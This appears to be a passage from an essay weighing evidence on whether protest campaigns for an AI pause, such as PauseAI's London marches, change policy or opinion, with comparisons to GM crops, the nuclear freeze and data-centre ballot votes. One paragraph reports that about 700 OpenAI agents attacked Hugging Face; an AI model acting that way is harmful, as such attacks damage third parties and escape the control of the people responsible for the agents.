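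By the winter the groups were marching separately. Two weeks after PauseAI's march, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion walked from the BBC to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, and Mills both describe the event, and Mills puts the crowd in the hundreds. A joint march might have drawn a somewhat larger crowd, depending on how many people went to both. The two marches also put different demands to the government. PauseAI's called for a moratorium, while Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for "greater democratic oversight and regulation".

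### The news came first

PauseAI UK's biggest gain in supporters came in September 2026, and news stories probably caused most of it. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, but doesn't say whether they became members, signed a petition or just left an email address.

Alarming stories about AI had been building up for weeks, and *« On vit dans une dystopie »* (Maari, 2026) links the growth of protest to two of them. About 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade. *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent.

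Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, gives much the same explanation. He told Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed", and he credited Coxon. The protest at Downing Street came after most of the sign-ups, so it can't have caused them. (Foot dates it to Tuesday 15 September and IBTimes UK to the Wednesday.) Coxon's resignation also prompted an emergency protest, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, and this was probably the same one.

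This is the reverse causation that makes any protest hard to evaluate, and here the order of events is unusually clear. The government seems to have been listening to the same warnings. On the Tuesday of that week, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing the technology, a description that fits researchers better than marchers.

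The earlier protests may still have helped. Someone frightened by Coxon's warning could find a group that already had a name, a website, trained volunteers and a date for its next event. The first Tea Party rallies seem to have worked in a similar way, by leaving behind an organisation that could use a later opportunity. Some recruits are very committed. Huck's reporter met a student, Laiba Rehman, who had put her degree on hold to volunteer.

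Most of the new supporters did not march, though. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000 and all 1,000 people on the November march were new supporters, 19 in 20 new supporters would have stayed away.

Huck mentions that, during the autumn, Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees and Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts. Either piece of news could worry people more than a march would. A researcher could partly separate the effect of the protests from that of the news, because organisers fixed the dates of the October, November and December protests in advance. If searches about AI regulation jumped in mid-September but did not rise on 21 November, that would suggest the news was the cause. Gethin and Pons used planned protests in this way, but the smallest wave they studied had about 12,000 counted participants. A march of 1,000 may be too small to show up in national data.

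### Letters, speeches and meetings

PauseAI UK can point to real contact with politicians. By its own account:

- In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The complaint was that the company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before release.
- In December 2025 the group proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent every MP a briefing and drafted some of the speeches.
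- In February 2026 it ran a conference in the European Parliament, where one of the main architects of the EU's AI Act spoke.

Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have contributed, but so may the press coverage, the institute's own requests or a decision Google had already made. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second Commons chamber where MPs hold debates but don't vote on legislation.

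All of this happened before the march of 28 February. Until then, the largest British protest about AI had drawn a few dozen people, so MPs can't have been responding to big crowds. The work PauseAI UK describes is lobbying, and a group can write letters and brief MPs without holding protests. Its organisers would answer that protests and conferences bring in the volunteers who do the lobbying, which is plausible. The whole operation costs only about £100,000 a year, so it wouldn't need much influence to be worth the money.

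National newspapers and technology magazines covered the February march, although the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon dominated AI headlines that week. The march's main demand was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle, so his statement can't count as a result of the march.

Britain still has no AI law of the kind the marchers want. In February PauseAI complained that the government had not even held a consultation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since called for an AI act and an independent regulator, Anadolu reports, but the committee can only make recommendations.

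On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The speech came nine days after PauseAI's march reached Downing Street, and an international agreement is closer to PauseAI's aims than to Pull the Plug's. But Burnham did not propose a pause, and the researchers' warnings would explain the speech at least as well as the march does.

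### Most people already agreed

In October 2023, 60 percent of people in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74 percent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities. The poll, by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, appears in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). British protests about AI were tiny at the time, so they can't have created these majorities.

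Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reports a later survey, from before the February march, in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and benefit to society ahead of economic gains and speed. This doesn't show that support rose from 60 to 90 percent, because the questions were different. Almost anyone can agree that safety should come first, while a global ban is a specific and drastic policy. A campaign group commissioned the earlier poll, and the group's choice of wording may have helped its side.

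Neither survey can show how opinion changed over the autumn, and pollsters don't seem to have repeated either question since. If they asked the 2023 question in polls of 1,000 people before and after the marches, chance alone could move the answer by about 4 points in either direction, whereas large American protests have mostly moved opinion by less than 1 point. Measuring a change to within 1 point would take about 18,000 people in each poll, and the result would still combine the effect of the marches with that of Coxon, Hubinger and the hacking.

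With majorities this large, protesters have more room to make people care about the issue than to win them over. Someone may support a ban when a pollster asks and never think about it again, so a better measure of success would be how many people name AI among the country's most important problems or say it will affect their vote.

### Data centres on the ballot

American campaigners have had far more success against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of which would restrict construction. They sided against data centres on nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject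 Projects* (2026).

Protests against data centres were already under way. About 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital in February, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Opponents there and elsewhere had also begun to overlap with the wider AI movement, and some of the people outside OpenAI's office in October carried signs about water. The votes could therefore look like the movement's first big victory.

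Local harms are enough to explain most of it, even without protest. Opponents complained about higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which affect people who live nearby, while most of a data centre's benefits go elsewhere. A town might vote the same way on a chemical plant. Someone who votes to protect the local water supply hasn't expressed a view on whether companies should stop developing more powerful AI.

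The results can't show whether protest added anything, because opponents won in 40 of the 41 places. Suppose protesters had been active in 20 of them. Even if the one defeat happened in a place without protests, opponents would have won 20 out of 20 with protests and 20 out of 21 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would be more informative to compare towns facing projects of similar size and similar rises in electricity bills, and check whether opponents won by larger margins where there had been more protests.

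Organising probably mattered most before election day. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents collect signatures or press their council to hold a vote. Towns where nobody did this aren't among the 41, and some of them may have approved a data centre with hardly any argument. The near-perfect record therefore comes from places where opponents were already organised enough to force a vote, and it is weak evidence of how often data centres are rejected overall.

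Where a petition can force a vote, it is fairer to compare towns where petitions just reached the required number of signatures with towns where they just missed it. These towns should otherwise be much alike. If far fewer data centres are built in the towns that just qualified, then getting the question onto the ballot made the difference. That would be evidence for patient local organising, but not necessarily for protest, because campaigners can collect signatures at a stall as well as at a march.

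## How far do these findings support mass campaigns on AI?

The research only weakly supports mass campaigns on AI. A big march would probably bring the issue a week or two of attention, and an early one might leave behind a stronger organisation. But the best-known estimates come from much larger movements, whose demands a single government or party could meet. The most ambitious AI campaigners want an international pause on building more powerful systems, and that would require several governments and all the leading companies to act.

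No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to AI protests, so predictions of their effect have to rely on evidence from other movements.

### Where the comparisons break down

The 3.5 percent figure comes from campaigns to topple governments, whereas a pause needs at least two governments to stay in place and cooperate. Reaching 3.5 percent would take about 12 million protesters in the United States and 49 million in China, where police break up far smaller crowds. Large protests also seem to succeed partly because soldiers and officials change sides. The nearest equivalent in an AI company is a researcher who resigns. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seems to have brought PauseAI UK more supporters than any march, but nobody has reported that a march prompted it.

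Unlike AI campaigners, the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of people at its first big rallies and a party to vote for. PauseAI is deliberately nonpartisan, as da Rui and Fournes (2026) explain in *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement* (Fournes is the group's chief executive). Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. That leaves room to persuade people on all sides, but it also means that angrier, better-organised supporters have no obvious candidate to vote for.

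The civil rights movement could show the country an injustice that was already happening, and its opponents attacked peaceful marchers in front of cameras. Campaigners on AI can't show a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the police have had no reason to attack a few hundred people walking through London. Nearer harms are easier to show. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people, in which the risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, came last in every demographic group. People who respond to a message in a survey may not attend a march, but the result fits the success of campaigns against data centres, where opponents could point to their electricity bills.

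Each protest also achieves less when several governments must agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause requires three governments and each has a 20 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all three agree is 0.8 percent. A campaign that raises one government's chance to 30 percent lifts the total to 1.2 percent, and one that does the same in all three countries lifts it to 2.7 percent. In practice, one government's agreement might make the others more likely to agree, which would help the campaigners.

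### A deliberately naive estimate

The largest AI march so far drew at most about 1,000 people, and the best-known estimate for the Tea Party is 12.59 votes per protester:

1,000 × 12.59 = 12,590 votes

That is an average of 19 votes in each of Britain's 650 constituencies. Only Hendon and Poole had majorities that small at the 2024 general election.

Almost every assumption behind the calculation fails. The Tea Party's votes went to the Republicans, but no large British party proposes a pause. The Tea Party rallies seem to have started local groups across the country, whereas the London march was a single event. The share of local residents who attended the rallies was also more than 100 times the share of Britons who attended the march, and nobody knows whether the ratio of votes to protesters holds when so few people protest. The rallies were followed 19 months later by a low-turnout midterm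 election, while Britain may not hold a general election until 2029.

The calculation gives a very different result for the recent American protest waves that Gethin and Pons studied. In the five waves with daily survey data, which averaged about 573,000 counted participants, willingness to vote for Donald Trump was 0.1 points higher in counties with protests than in others. About 158 million people voted in 2020, so 0.1 points is 158,000 votes lost, or about 0.3 for each protester.

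| Guide | Votes per protester | Votes from 1,000 protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, main estimate | 12.59 | 12,590 |
| Tea Party, using the highest crowd counts | 6.10 | 6,100 |
| Tea Party, bottom of the 95 percent range | about 4 | about 4,000 |
| Average of five recent waves | about −0.3 | about −300 |

The negative estimate in the last row can't be distinguished from zero, because its 95 percent range runs from 1,900 votes gained to 2,500 lost. The conversion is also crude, since it treats a survey answer as a vote and applies a county effect to the whole country. It is still a better guide than one famous success. A group planning a march of 1,000 people should plan on gaining no extra votes.

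### Europe and genetically modified crops

In the 1990s, European campaigners tried to stop genetically modified crops, which, like AI, were a new technology that rich companies were keen to sell. The campaigners feared harms that nobody had yet observed, and they largely succeeded.

The first large shipments of genetically modified (GM) soybeans reached Europe from America in late 1996. In March 1996, British ministers had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither event involved GM crops, but both made people more suspicious of official assurances and of genetics. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its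 own products in 1998, and the big supermarkets followed. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crop until May 2004.

AI campaigners can take some encouragement from this, because the movement had no giant marches. Small groups got into the news by pulling up trial crops or occupying company offices. Events outside the campaigners' control then moved opinion quickly, and organisations that had worked on the issue for years were ready to use them.

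The movement was large, though. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM crops. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had offices and members across the continent, and farmers and consumer groups joined them. The campaign also had allies in government, with Green politicians running the environment ministries of France and Italy, two of the five countries that blocked approvals. AI campaigners have favourable polls but no ministers who want a pause.

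The campaigners against GM crops also needed much less from governments. A company could not sell a GM crop in Europe without approval, so a handful of governments could stop new crops by withholding their votes. In most countries a company needs no permission to train a more powerful AI model, so AI campaigners have to get a new law passed, which their opponents only have to delay.

A halt in Europe alone also did a lot for people who didn't want to eat GM food or have it growing nearby, even though American farmers carried on planting it and Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soy a year for animal feed. A ban on AI that covered only Europe would do little for someone who thinks a powerful system could escape control wherever it is built. European shoppers also gave up very little, because GM soy was no tastier than other soy and hardly cheaper. People who use AI every day might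 notice a halt, although a pause on training new models need not take away the ones they already have.

Nobody can say how much of the moratorium was due to protest. The United States had the same crops and companies but no moratorium. Its campaign was weaker, but it also had no mad cow crisis. The comparison is therefore consistent with protest having mattered, and also with the food scare having been the main cause.

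### Other technologies that governments held back

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s had the goal closest to PauseAI's. American campaigners asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, with checks on both sides. About a million people gathered in New York on 12 June 1982, voters in nine states backed the freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting it in May 1983.

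The freeze never happened. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in November 1983, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. Reagan later softened his language on nuclear weapons, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that eliminated a class of missiles. The movement may deserve some credit for that, though Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably mattered at least as much. So a crowd a thousand times larger than any AI march failed to win its main demand, though it may have helped bring about the treaty five years later.

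The clearest successes had narrow targets. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, and several Swedish environmental groups wrote an open letter against a balloon flight that Harvard researchers were planning in Sweden. The flight would have tested equipment for research into cooling the planet with reflective particles. About five weeks later, the university's advisory committee recommended postponing it. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The letter was probably decisive, given the timing. But the campaigners faced one university team with little money at stake, a very different opponent from a company that has spent billions on computing.

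In other cases a disaster or discovery was a major cause of the change in policy. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement from the 1970s and a Green party that grew out of it, but Angela Merkel's government had just extended the lives of the country's reactors when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. It reversed course within months. Campaigners also helped to turn Americans against aerosol cans that used CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries agreed to cut CFCs worldwide in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then the main manufacturer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes, whereas AI companies have no substitute product ready to sell.

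These cases show that governments can hold back a profitable or strategically useful technology, which some people doubt. They can't show how often protest brings this about, because the list includes only technologies that somebody stopped or limited. A fair count would include the failures, such as the campaigns against GM crops in America and 5G phone masts in Britain.

Even when governments restrain a technology after protests, the protests may not have made the difference. Suppose governments would restrain a type of technology 30 percent of the time without protests and 50 percent of the time with them. Of 100 such technologies that drew protests, 50 would be restrained, but 30 of those would have been restrained anyway. The protests would have made the difference in only 20 of the 50 successes, or 40 percent, even though all 50 had protests.

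### The case for a movement

Dickens, whose average of the weather studies appears earlier, doesn't expect a pause campaign to succeed. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he called it a bad plan but the least bad he had heard of, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 percent. He was "pretty confident" that peaceful demonstrations help, but less sure about small ones, because the better studies all cover nationwide protests. Pause protests had produced no big visible effects that year, which he counted as weak evidence against them.

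He still planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, but not mainly because of its protests. He preferred political advocacy in principle, and thought the group's most important work might be its letter-writing campaigns. One of these, in May 2025, asked members of Congress to reject a ten-year ban on AI regulation.

PauseAI's own argument is about politicians' incentives. Da Rui and Fournes think some legislators already accept the case for AI risk but do nothing because no voters are asking them to act. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament, MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to supply that support, and uses marches mainly to show how many people care and how strongly.

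They list five conditions for a treaty:

- enough visible public support to make signing it popular
- agreement among experts and leaders that a pause is the responsible choice
- enough political will in several major governments to make refusing unattractive
- a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
- an organisation that can turn a sudden shock into political action

PauseAI claims to help with the first, third and fifth. Evidence from other movements best supports the fifth, since the anti-GM groups and the Tea Party both seem to have gained from being organised already when an opportunity came. Da Rui and Fournes also cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign of 1964. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those who went tended to have friends who were going and previous experience of organising. That suggests a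 group should put its effort into local chapters and use marches to recruit members for them.

There is less evidence for the first condition. A politician who asks for more public support may mean it, or may be declining politely. At a first meeting, staff in a politician's office told a founder of PauseAI Australia that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls showed that most Australians were worried about it. If that is typical, a few dozen letters might do as much as a march.

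Governments can also act without public pressure. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The largest AI protest until then had drawn about 300 people, in another country. When a commenter raised this case, PauseAI conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public support. It makes the narrower claim that one official can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international agreement needs voters' support. That is plausible, though governments have agreed to some arms treaties without a mass movement demanding them.

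PauseAI's campaign is cheap. The group has spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and has groups in more than 15 countries. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the money would build a large, effective movement in under two years, but this is a fundraiser's estimate that nobody has tested.

A low-cost campaign is worthwhile only if its average effect is positive. Suppose a campaign has a 60 percent chance of improving the odds of a good outcome and a 40 percent chance of worsening them by the same amount. Its expected value is a fifth that of a campaign certain to help. If the possible damage is one and a half times the possible gain, the expected value is zero. The studies suggest that peaceful marches rarely turn the public against a cause, so the argument that a campaign could do more harm than good depends on other kinds of harm.

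### What could go wrong

Marches could tie AI to one side of politics, much as the Floyd protests widened the gap between the parties. This matters more for a treaty than for most laws, because the US Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority, which in practice takes votes from both parties. *Don’t Associate AI Safety With Activism*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, predicts without offering data that PauseAI's activist style "will soon repel more people than it draws". The experiments on climate protest suggest that activists can become unpopular while support for their cause barely changes, but those protests were more disruptive than PauseAI's.

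A commenter in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* similarly worries that this kind of protest makes the cause look ridiculous to people who know little about it. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, someone from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, pointed out that a statement on superintelligence by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had won far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. This is some evidence of a reputation problem, but the institute is richer and better known, so the comparison doesn't show that protesting put people off.

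Campaigners also disagree about whether to broaden the message. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for broadening it, since protests about future superintelligence with hedged demands "can only rally so many people". The article, which followed an attack that some opponents of AI had celebrated, suggests that a broad coalition might turn fear and anger into politics. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues against broadening, using an analogy. If someone says an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and then gives speeches about planning law, listeners will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

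Both arguments fit what has happened so far. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who came to the February 2026 march in London over present-day harms ended up backing a pause at the assembly afterwards. A supporter who attended disputes this, saying that each table listed its worries, extinction appeared on some lists because people who already believed in the risk were sitting there, and nobody changed their mind.

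People disagree about whether the speed of AI development favours a mass movement. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, researchers at Social Change Lab think social movements may be particularly well suited to a fast and unpredictable technology because they can press for caution on many problems at once. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks the speed makes a movement a poor tool, because the most useful policy depends on details that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing goes into training a model compared with running it. A movement would have to keep changing its demands, which is hard with thousands of people who joined for one of them.

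Da Rui and Fournes partly agree, since they say a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. They propose that PauseAI build support for one simple demand while policy groups work out the details. They also say they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared, but the weak point is that their supporters might not follow them.

Some people who want a pause worry that politicians will be pressured to act before they understand the risk. They want ministers to grasp why a system might escape control, because a minister who only wants to calm voters could pass a law that misses the danger. Their worry has a precedent in GM crops, which Europe restricted in response to public fear even though major scientific bodies concluded that the GM foods on sale were as safe as ordinary ones. The pressure would have had the same effect on governments whether or not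 the fear was justified.

Others might also take over the movement. On da Rui and Fournes's post, a commenter called Tsvi passed on an argument from a private chat that public anger tends to serve whoever is most skilled at politics. AI companies could set up a toothless self-regulator, win an exemption for their own "safety research", and leave only their competitors bound by the rules. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to restrain the railways, which may have later used it against competitors. Tsvi supports campaigning for a halt and didn't find the argument decisive.

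PauseAI replied that its demand is clear and would be hard to distort, and that it can withdraw its name from a local group that drifts. These safeguards might protect PauseAI, but they don't stop a legislature from passing a weak law and calling it a pause. Another commenter, who knows the group's French work, thought that some public movement on AI was unavoidable and that it was better to have one focused on catastrophic risks. If so, it is more useful to compare this movement with a less careful one than with no movement at all.

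### Tests that campaigners could run

Researchers could settle some of these disputes fairly cheaply. The easiest first step would be to repeat Vandeweerdt's study of climate protest using real news articles about AI marches. One group would read an article about a protest, a second would read an article about the same AI issue with no mention of protest, and a third would read nothing. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the protest from the effect of thinking about AI. The questions should cover support for a pause, trust in researchers who warn about AI, and, to test the critics' main fear, whether people see AI regulation as a left-wing cause.

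A study would need about 9,800 people per group, or nearly 30,000 across three groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in support. With 2,450 per group, it could reliably detect only differences of 4 points or more.

News outlets could also publish stories about AI protests in weeks that researchers choose at random. In an experiment published in 2017, Harvard political scientist Gary King and his colleagues persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to do this with other topics, and social media posts about those topics increased. This method measures reactions in ordinary life, but stories in a few small outlets would probably shift attention more than opinion.

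Organisers control the dates of their own events, so they could run an experiment without outside help. The group behind the 50 "Freeze AI Now" rallies could draw lots next time to decide which half to hold two months after the others, then compare the two sets of places before the second round. With 25 places in each half, the study would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If the number of new volunteers typically varies by 10 from place to place, the rallies would have to bring in about 8 extra volunteers each, on average. It is reasonable to hope for that from a first rally, but not for a measurable shift in local votes. The drawback is that two half-sized days may get less national coverage than one big one.

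Polls before and after a march can pick up national effects. The three British polls in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* were taken before, during and after most of a planned wave of protests. With 2,000 different people in each poll, researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 4.4 points or more. Interviewing the same 2,000 people each time could cut that to about 2 points, if most of them give steady answers. This would still not separate the march's effect from that of other AI news in the same fortnight, so the polls should also run in a country with no march.

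Comparing rainy and dry protest sites cannot yet show whether AI protests work. With 50 sites, perhaps a dozen would be wet on the day, many of them under the same storm. But before a large national day of protest, researchers could publish how they will measure rain, which outcomes they will examine and which other dates they will use as placebo tests. That would stop them from choosing the version that gave the best result. Careful headcounts at every site would avoid the Tea Party study's uncertainty about crowd size.

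PauseAI could test its theory most directly without a march, using the letters its volunteers already write to their members of parliament. Volunteers could pick 325 of Britain's 650 MPs at random, concentrate on them for six months, and then count how many in each half had asked a question about AI risk, signed a letter or agreed to a meeting. If 5 percent of the other MPs had done at least one of these things, the study would reliably detect a rate of 11 percent among the chosen MPs. If the volunteers' letters made no difference, it would be hard to believe that legislators are only waiting to hear from their voters.
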